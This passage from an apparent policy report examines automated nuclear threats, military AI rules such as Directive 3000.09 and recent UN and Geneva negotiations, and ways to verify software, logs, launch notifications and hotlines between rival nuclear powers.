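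The first study surveyed 800 members of the public in September 2023. After the vague threat, 35% thought that Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored it. After an explicit nuclear threat of either kind, the share rose to 56%. Support for using missiles and strike aircraft to defend Estonia fell from 54% to 45%.

People who read about the automated system put the probability of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. They were also more likely to strongly oppose defying the threat (20% compared with 10.9%). Automation did not significantly change how threatening Russia seemed or how much people wanted to spend on defence, perhaps because any explicit nuclear threat raises both.

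The wording of the first study may have exaggerated the difference, since it stressed that a computer "rather than Putin" would decide. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this emphasis in a second study of about 1,060 people and in a third of 117 members of the British Parliament. All three studies produced some evidence that automated threats are more credible or more effective, but the results were inconsistent. The evidence is therefore stronger for explicit threats than for automated ones.

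Real-world threats would also be harder to verify. The participants knew that the system was switched on, but a government would have to rely on its rival's claims and what its spies could find out. If it thought there was a 50% chance that the system was real, the 12.3-point effect would fall to about six points. A leader might also keep a secret way to stop the launch, which would make the threat partly a bluff.

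*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) contrasts the use of automation to make threats with the Soviet Perimeter system, whose purpose was to guarantee retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz consider automated threats incredibly dangerous and do not recommend them, but they worry that a state might find them useful enough to try.

### Why credibility and accidents rise together

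If a state removes the person who might refuse to carry out its threat, the threat becomes more believable. A mistaken launch also becomes more likely, because the same person might have noticed that the warning was false.

A threat works by making defiance riskier than obedience. Its force therefore depends on the difference between the chance of nuclear use if the rival defies it and the chance if the rival obeys. The table uses invented figures.

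| Who decides | Nuclear use if the rival crosses the line | Nuclear use if it does not | Extra risk from crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leader | 20% | 0% | 20 points |
| A fairly reliable machine | 80% | 5% | 75 points |
| An unreliable machine | 80% | 50% | 30 points |

The fairly reliable machine makes the threat much stronger, but a rival that obeys now faces a 5% chance of nuclear attack instead of none. With the unreliable machine, obeying protects the rival much less. If a first strike could destroy most of the weapons behind the threat, so that L₂ is 30, the 50% chance of attack would also give the rival a reason to strike first. The owner could then be attacked because of a machine it installed to win a dispute.

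The public and politicians may disagree about how large the accident risk is. In the British studies, members of the public thought automated threats were more likely than other threats to cause accidental nuclear use, but members of Parliament did not. The survey included only 117 members of Parliament, so it could have missed a modest difference. If politicians do underestimate the risk, they will be slower to object when their own military proposes an automated system.

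The risk grows if both sides automate. If each system has a 5% chance of launching by mistake in a crisis and the errors are independent, there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one will launch. A resulting nuclear explosion on the other side's territory could then trigger that side's system, even though neither government had crossed the other's line.

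## Rules for military AI and the problem of checking them

Most rules for military AI concern who makes a decision. A rule can also set how reliable a system must be, or how much time people must have to check it. Suppose that software mistakes a harmless object for a threat in a share m of cases, and that its supervisor catches a share c of those mistakes. The chance of a mistaken attack is then

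m × (1 − c)

A promise to keep a human involved means little if that person has no time to find mistakes. Suppose, using invented figures, that software makes a certain mistake in 1% of cases and an officer must approve its decisions. If he has ten seconds to decide and catches one mistake in ten, the chance of a mistake getting through falls only to 0.9%. With two minutes he might catch six in ten, which would lower it to 0.4%. Software that made the mistake once in 1,000 cases would lower it to 0.1% even with no supervisor.

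### What the American directive requires

The main American rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomous weapons, those that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, although people often assume that it does. A commander might exercise that judgement hours before an attack, by choosing the area, the period and the type of target, and never see the object that the weapon hits.

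The directive is more detailed about reliability. Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts to it. If the weapon can't complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request new input from the operator. But the directive doesn't put a number on "sufficient confidence" and leaves minimum thresholds for risk and reliability to a senior official. The time limit applies to the weapon and does not guarantee the operator any time to think.

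Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces receive it. If a later change to its algorithms, targets or surroundings takes it beyond what they approved, they must review it again. They do not have to review weapons that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises the weapons and they target only objects, not people. Patriot and Aegis seem to qualify for this exemption. Exempt weapons still need ordinary testing and approval, but many of the best-documented mistaken attacks have involved air defence.

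The directive also leaves out software that is not part of a weapon, such as missile-warning programs and language models that summarise intelligence. It probably leaves out Maven, the targeting platform that American forces used in Iran. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system. Under that definition, reviewers could have asked before the war how Maven handled old data. But the Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects under way, and sending many more of them to the same three officials would leave less time for each.

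### American policy since June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires reliable AI and defines reliability as a system's ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions", but it does not state how often a system may fail. The update was due by 3 September, but no new version had appeared by the end of that month, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language summary of a Washington Post report. The 2023 text still seems to be in force.

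Trump's order also cancelled a Biden memorandum of October 2024 "and associated guidance". That guidance probably includes a framework that barred agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In December 2024 Congress adopted a policy that AI should not compromise the need for human action in executing such a decision. That principle remains in law, but the framework's protection for the information that reaches the president may no longer apply. Trump's order provides for a classified annex, which could have restored that protection.

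In September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply drones and other autonomous systems across the armed forces. *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes his complaint that war "is changing faster than the process to support it". Vincent obtained a memo of 30 November setting out the command's approved mission, and quotes it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Under that mission, the command is to work with industry to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to win "the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive weapons with cheap ones. The quoted mission includes no aim for human judgement or reliability, although Directive 3000.09 would still apply.

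The command should begin work by 1 October 2027, but it is still only a plan. Vincent writes that a new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* argues that the president can create it under existing law, though its planned budget and purchasing powers may need new legislation.

*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, covers targeting guidance that the Pentagon approved in April but did not publish. The guidance describes a future shift from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put people on the loop instead of in it. According to the guidance, the speed of future wars may also require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that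 a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both accounts can be true, because the guidance describes a possible future and the official was describing the present.

A GAO survey published in October gives some evidence of how closely the Pentagon follows its existing guidelines. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises the survey, which covered officials from ten AI projects. Four officials said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's 2021 principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system after deployment. The office that teaches these principles had filled only three of its ten posts. Ten projects are too few to estimate a rate for all 300 projects, and some were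 at an early stage. The principles come from a memo, which has less force than a directive.

A Pentagon memo on counter-drone weapons, reproduced in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, tells officials to treat delay as an operational risk and generally to finish legal reviews within ten days. It also tells them not to repeat a weapons safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. This avoids unnecessary work, but it can be hard to tell in advance which software changes are material.

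### Promises to keep people in control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their own summaries of the meeting. The statement was political and included no way to verify compliance. It covered only that decision, so each side remained free to let machines detect missiles, assess warnings and advise leaders.

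In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a broader resolution calling for "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The opponents were six of the nine nuclear-armed states (North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States) and Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The resolution is not legally binding.

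The United States, Britain and France jointly promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop, so those three governments were not rejecting the principle. The wording may have been part of the problem, because it covers whole systems. Once a president gives an order, computers already relay it without a person approving each step, and a government might worry that "human control" would forbid this. The nine opponents may have had different reasons. RTVI also quotes Trump's broader objection at the UN in September 2026, when he rejected any attempt at global control of AI.

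Trump and Xi reached a further understanding when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the main account of it on television on 20 November. According to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

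The broader of Bessent's two versions could cover every shot from an automated ship's gun, but the narrower one would allow machines to choose all the targets once a president had ordered a war. It is also unclear whether a person who only monitors a machine counts as "involved". Reuters cites no written agreement, and a television interview with one side's treasury secretary is weak evidence of what the other side accepted, weaker than the two matching summaries of 2024.

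### The Geneva decision on autonomous weapons

Talks about autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Any rules they produce would apply to conventional weapons, not to nuclear warning or launch systems. The rules could still affect nuclear stability, since a drone or a ship's gun could start a clash between nuclear powers.

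On 21 November 2026 the members agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. A group of government experts will recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) stresses that the decision creates no new restrictions.

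Accounts differ on who prevented a stronger mandate. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relies on Reuters, says the United States, Russia and Israel opposed a plan that about 100 countries supported. NetNewsLedger, which relies on the Associated Press, attributes the accusation to campaigners and names only Russia and the United States. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) adds that several meetings were cancelled because of Russian objections over procedure. The conference decides by consensus, so no recorded vote can settle the matter. But the Reuters version is plausible, because all three countries had voted against a General Assembly resolution on these weapons in December 2025. The resolution passed by 164 votes to 6, with China abstaining.

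Before the conference, the campaign group Human Rights Watch complained that some states were "weaponizing" the consensus rule (*Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). A vote would have produced a stronger text, but the states that build most autonomous weapons might not have joined it.

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the experts had agreed on a set of possible rules before the conference, but not on whether these should be binding. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, another summary of the Washington Post report, says that American and Russian diplomats got several safeguards removed in the final stage. One would have required a person to verify a target that AI had chosen, and others would have required weapons to operate "predictably" and "reliably". The Post's account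 comes from unnamed people who followed the closed talks, and neither government answered the newspaper's questions.

The table shows what each rule or proposal covers.

| Rule or proposal | Who decides | How reliable the system must be | How much time people have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | People exercise "appropriate" judgement | Realistic tests, but no maximum failure rate | No minimum |
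| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | People decide on nuclear use | Not covered | Not covered |
| General Assembly's demand, 2025 | People control and oversee nuclear command | Not covered | Not covered |
| Shenzhen understanding, in Bessent's account | A person is involved in major operations | Not specified | Not specified |
| Geneva safeguards removed in September 2026 | A person verifies targets that AI selects | "Reliable" and "predictable" | Not covered |
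| Five-second proposal for American forces | Commanders may waive the delay | Not covered | At least five seconds |

Governments may prefer rules about who decides because such rules do little to restrict their forces. A limit on failure rates could keep a weapon out of service for years, and a minimum time for decisions could cause a military to lose a battle.

### Why rivals cannot easily inspect software

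Nuclear arms control has worked best with things that inspectors can count. Under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, American and Russian inspectors could visit each other's bases and count the warheads on a missile they chose. Hiding extra missiles was difficult because they are large and take years to build.

Suppose a treaty bans a certain component from air-defence batteries, and a state has secretly put it in 10 of its 100 batteries. Inspectors who visit 20 at random have a 90% chance of finding at least one violation. But if the component is a program that crews can replace in an hour, and inspectors have to give a day's notice, the inspectors will probably find no violations. A state could also comply in peacetime and install the program on the first day of a war. Sometimes a crew would only need to switch from manual to automatic mode.

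A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file, could help a little. Any change to the file produces a different fingerprint, so if the installed program's fingerprint matches that of a program the inspectors have approved, the two are almost certainly identical. But the inspectors would have to trust the equipment that calculates the fingerprint. They could not tell whether the owner had another version ready, and they would have to approve the program again after every update.

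Inspectors would also need to understand the software they were approving. They could not find the conditions under which a neural network reports an attack by reading its code, so they would have to test it. Even the owners of such software struggle to show by testing that it is reliable.

A state that allowed enough access for good tests would take a serious risk. A rival with a copy of the state's missile classifier could train a program to find inputs that fool it, as researchers did with KataGo, and design decoys based on those inputs. An inspection that reveals more about a system's reliability also gives an enemy more help in defeating it. Because governments have this legitimate reason to refuse inspections, a refusal does not prove that they are cheating.

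### What a human signature proves

A state could offer records showing that an officer approved every attack, but a signature would not show how long the officer examined the target. The pace of attacks does not show this either. On the first day of the war with Iran, American forces hit at least one target every 86 seconds on average, but many officers worked at the same time and had prepared some targets in advance.

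An officer who approves 99% of a machine's recommendations may be accepting them without thinking, or he may be checking each one carefully and finding that the machine is right 99% of the time. Trainers can tell the difference by mixing known mistakes into his work. By the method used earlier for clean tests, an officer who rejects all 60 planted mistakes probably misses fewer than 5% of mistakes of that kind. Trainers should run the test on separate equipment so that no planted mistake reaches a live display. An officer who passes may still be less careful in the third week of a war than in an exercise.

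A commander can use such a test to find out whether supervision works. A rival shown the results would have to trust that the state had not rehearsed the test or chosen its best officers to take it.

### Independent tests and protected logs

Testing is most useful inside the state that owns the system, because the testers can examine secret code. They should not report to the people who want the weapon. Directive 3000.09 gives part of this job to the independent test office whose staff Hegseth cut by half. According to The National Law Review, a Senate committee's bill would create a command much like the one Hegseth proposed, with its own operational test authority. This could speed up useful tests, but the command would be judging weapons it exists to promote.

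Rivals could compare test methods without exchanging the software. For example, they might agree that every missile-warning program should be tested against simulated sunlight, damaged messages and the loss of one sensor. Neither could confirm that the other had run the tests. An agreed list might still prevent some accidents, since each government wants to avoid false alarms in its own warning system.

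Logs help investigators after something has gone wrong, as the Aegis recordings did in the Vincennes case. A useful log would include the sensor data, the software version, the system's recommendation, what the officer saw and how long the officer had to respond. Since September 2026 the Pentagon has required teams that use AI to write or test software to record the models, versions and important datasets they used (MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*). These records help trace a fault to its origin, but they do not cover decisions in combat.

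A government might alter its log before showing it to anyone. To prevent this, a computer can add a fingerprint h to each entry that also depends on the one before:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

where H is the function that produces the fingerprint. Anyone who changes an old entry changes every fingerprint after it. Two navies could exchange their latest fingerprints every hour, which would reveal practically nothing about the logs themselves. If a ship then shot down an aircraft, its government could release that hour's entries and the other side could check that nobody had rewritten them. But the fingerprints cannot show whether the entries were true when the computer recorded them. A government might also refuse to release entries that showed how far its radar could see.

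### Notifications, incident reports and hotlines

States can notify each other of missile launches without giving access to their software. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and Russia give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, including the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact. China is not a party to the agreement.

Suppose that early-warning officers see 100 harmless launches a year and that advance notices explain 95 of them, leaving five that need an urgent explanation. If a real attack comes once in 1,000 years, an unexplained launch is about 20 times more likely to be an attack than it would be without the notices, but the chance is still only 0.02%. The main benefit is that officers have 95 fewer occasions a year to make a mistake. An attacker could announce a test as cover, so officers should still compare the missile's path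 with the notice. The notice also has to reach the officers, and Norway's did not in 1995.

Incident reporting also has a precedent. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. Today's nuclear powers could extend this agreement to cover spoofed sensor data or an armed drone that has left its assigned area. A government could report what had happened and what its forces would do next without explaining the fault in its code.

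A duty to report accidents would give officials a routine way to explain them. If officials say nothing, a rival may take an accident for a deliberate act, as the models did in Payne's games. Reports could also reveal which systems are weak, and a government may be embarrassed or fear that its rival will accuse it of lying. But a rival may learn of an accident anyway. Brezhnev wrote to Carter about the alarm of November 1979 within a week.

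Hotlines can carry these reports quickly, but a denial over a hotline is weak evidence. It changes the odds of an attack by

P(denial if there is an attack) ÷ P(denial if there is no attack)

An attacker and an innocent government would both deny an attack. If both are certain to deny it, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the listener learns nothing from the call. The caller needs to give the other side something it can check, such as where a stray missile will land. Even this may take longer than the two minutes the leader has left in the earlier submarine example.

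A hotline also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Using hotlines regularly and agreeing in advance on what officials should report might make such refusals less likely, but neither can compel a government to talk when it wants to show anger.

### Forces that do not depend on a fast launch

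A state can reduce the danger of faulty software by changing when it plans to fire, even if nobody improves or inspects the software. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state has one convincing false alarm every ten years, and that a leader who must decide in minutes has a 10% chance of launching because of it. The risk of a mistaken launch is then about 1% a year, or 26% over 30 years. Software that eliminated nine out of ten of these alarms would lower the 30-year risk to 3%. If the state planned to retaliate only after nuclear explosions on its territory, a false alarm could not cause a launch by itself, though a leader might still abandon the plan in a panic.

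The main objection to giving up launch on warning is that a state could lose many weapons while it waited. The United States has about 400 missiles in silos, each with one warhead. An attack that destroyed them all would destroy about 22% of its 1,800 deployed warheads. The country would also lose any bombers on the ground and submarines in port, but its submarines at sea could still retaliate. A state that keeps most of its weapons in known silos would lose a much larger share, and its rival would have more reason to strike first. It would have to build mobile launchers or submarines before it could safely give up launch on warning.

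A promise to wait is also as hard to verify as software, because it consists of orders and training. In 1994 the American and Russian presidents agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries. Neither country could verify that the other had complied, and crews could restore the old targets within minutes.

Physical changes are easier to check. If a state stores its warheads several hours' drive from its missiles, inspectors can confirm that the missiles are unarmed, and satellites may detect the convoys that return the warheads. But those convoys could cause alarm in a crisis. If one side needed five hours to rearm its missiles and the other needed ten, the faster side would have five hours in which its rival could not retaliate with its own missiles. Both sides would therefore need to keep some nuclear-armed submarines at sea at all times.
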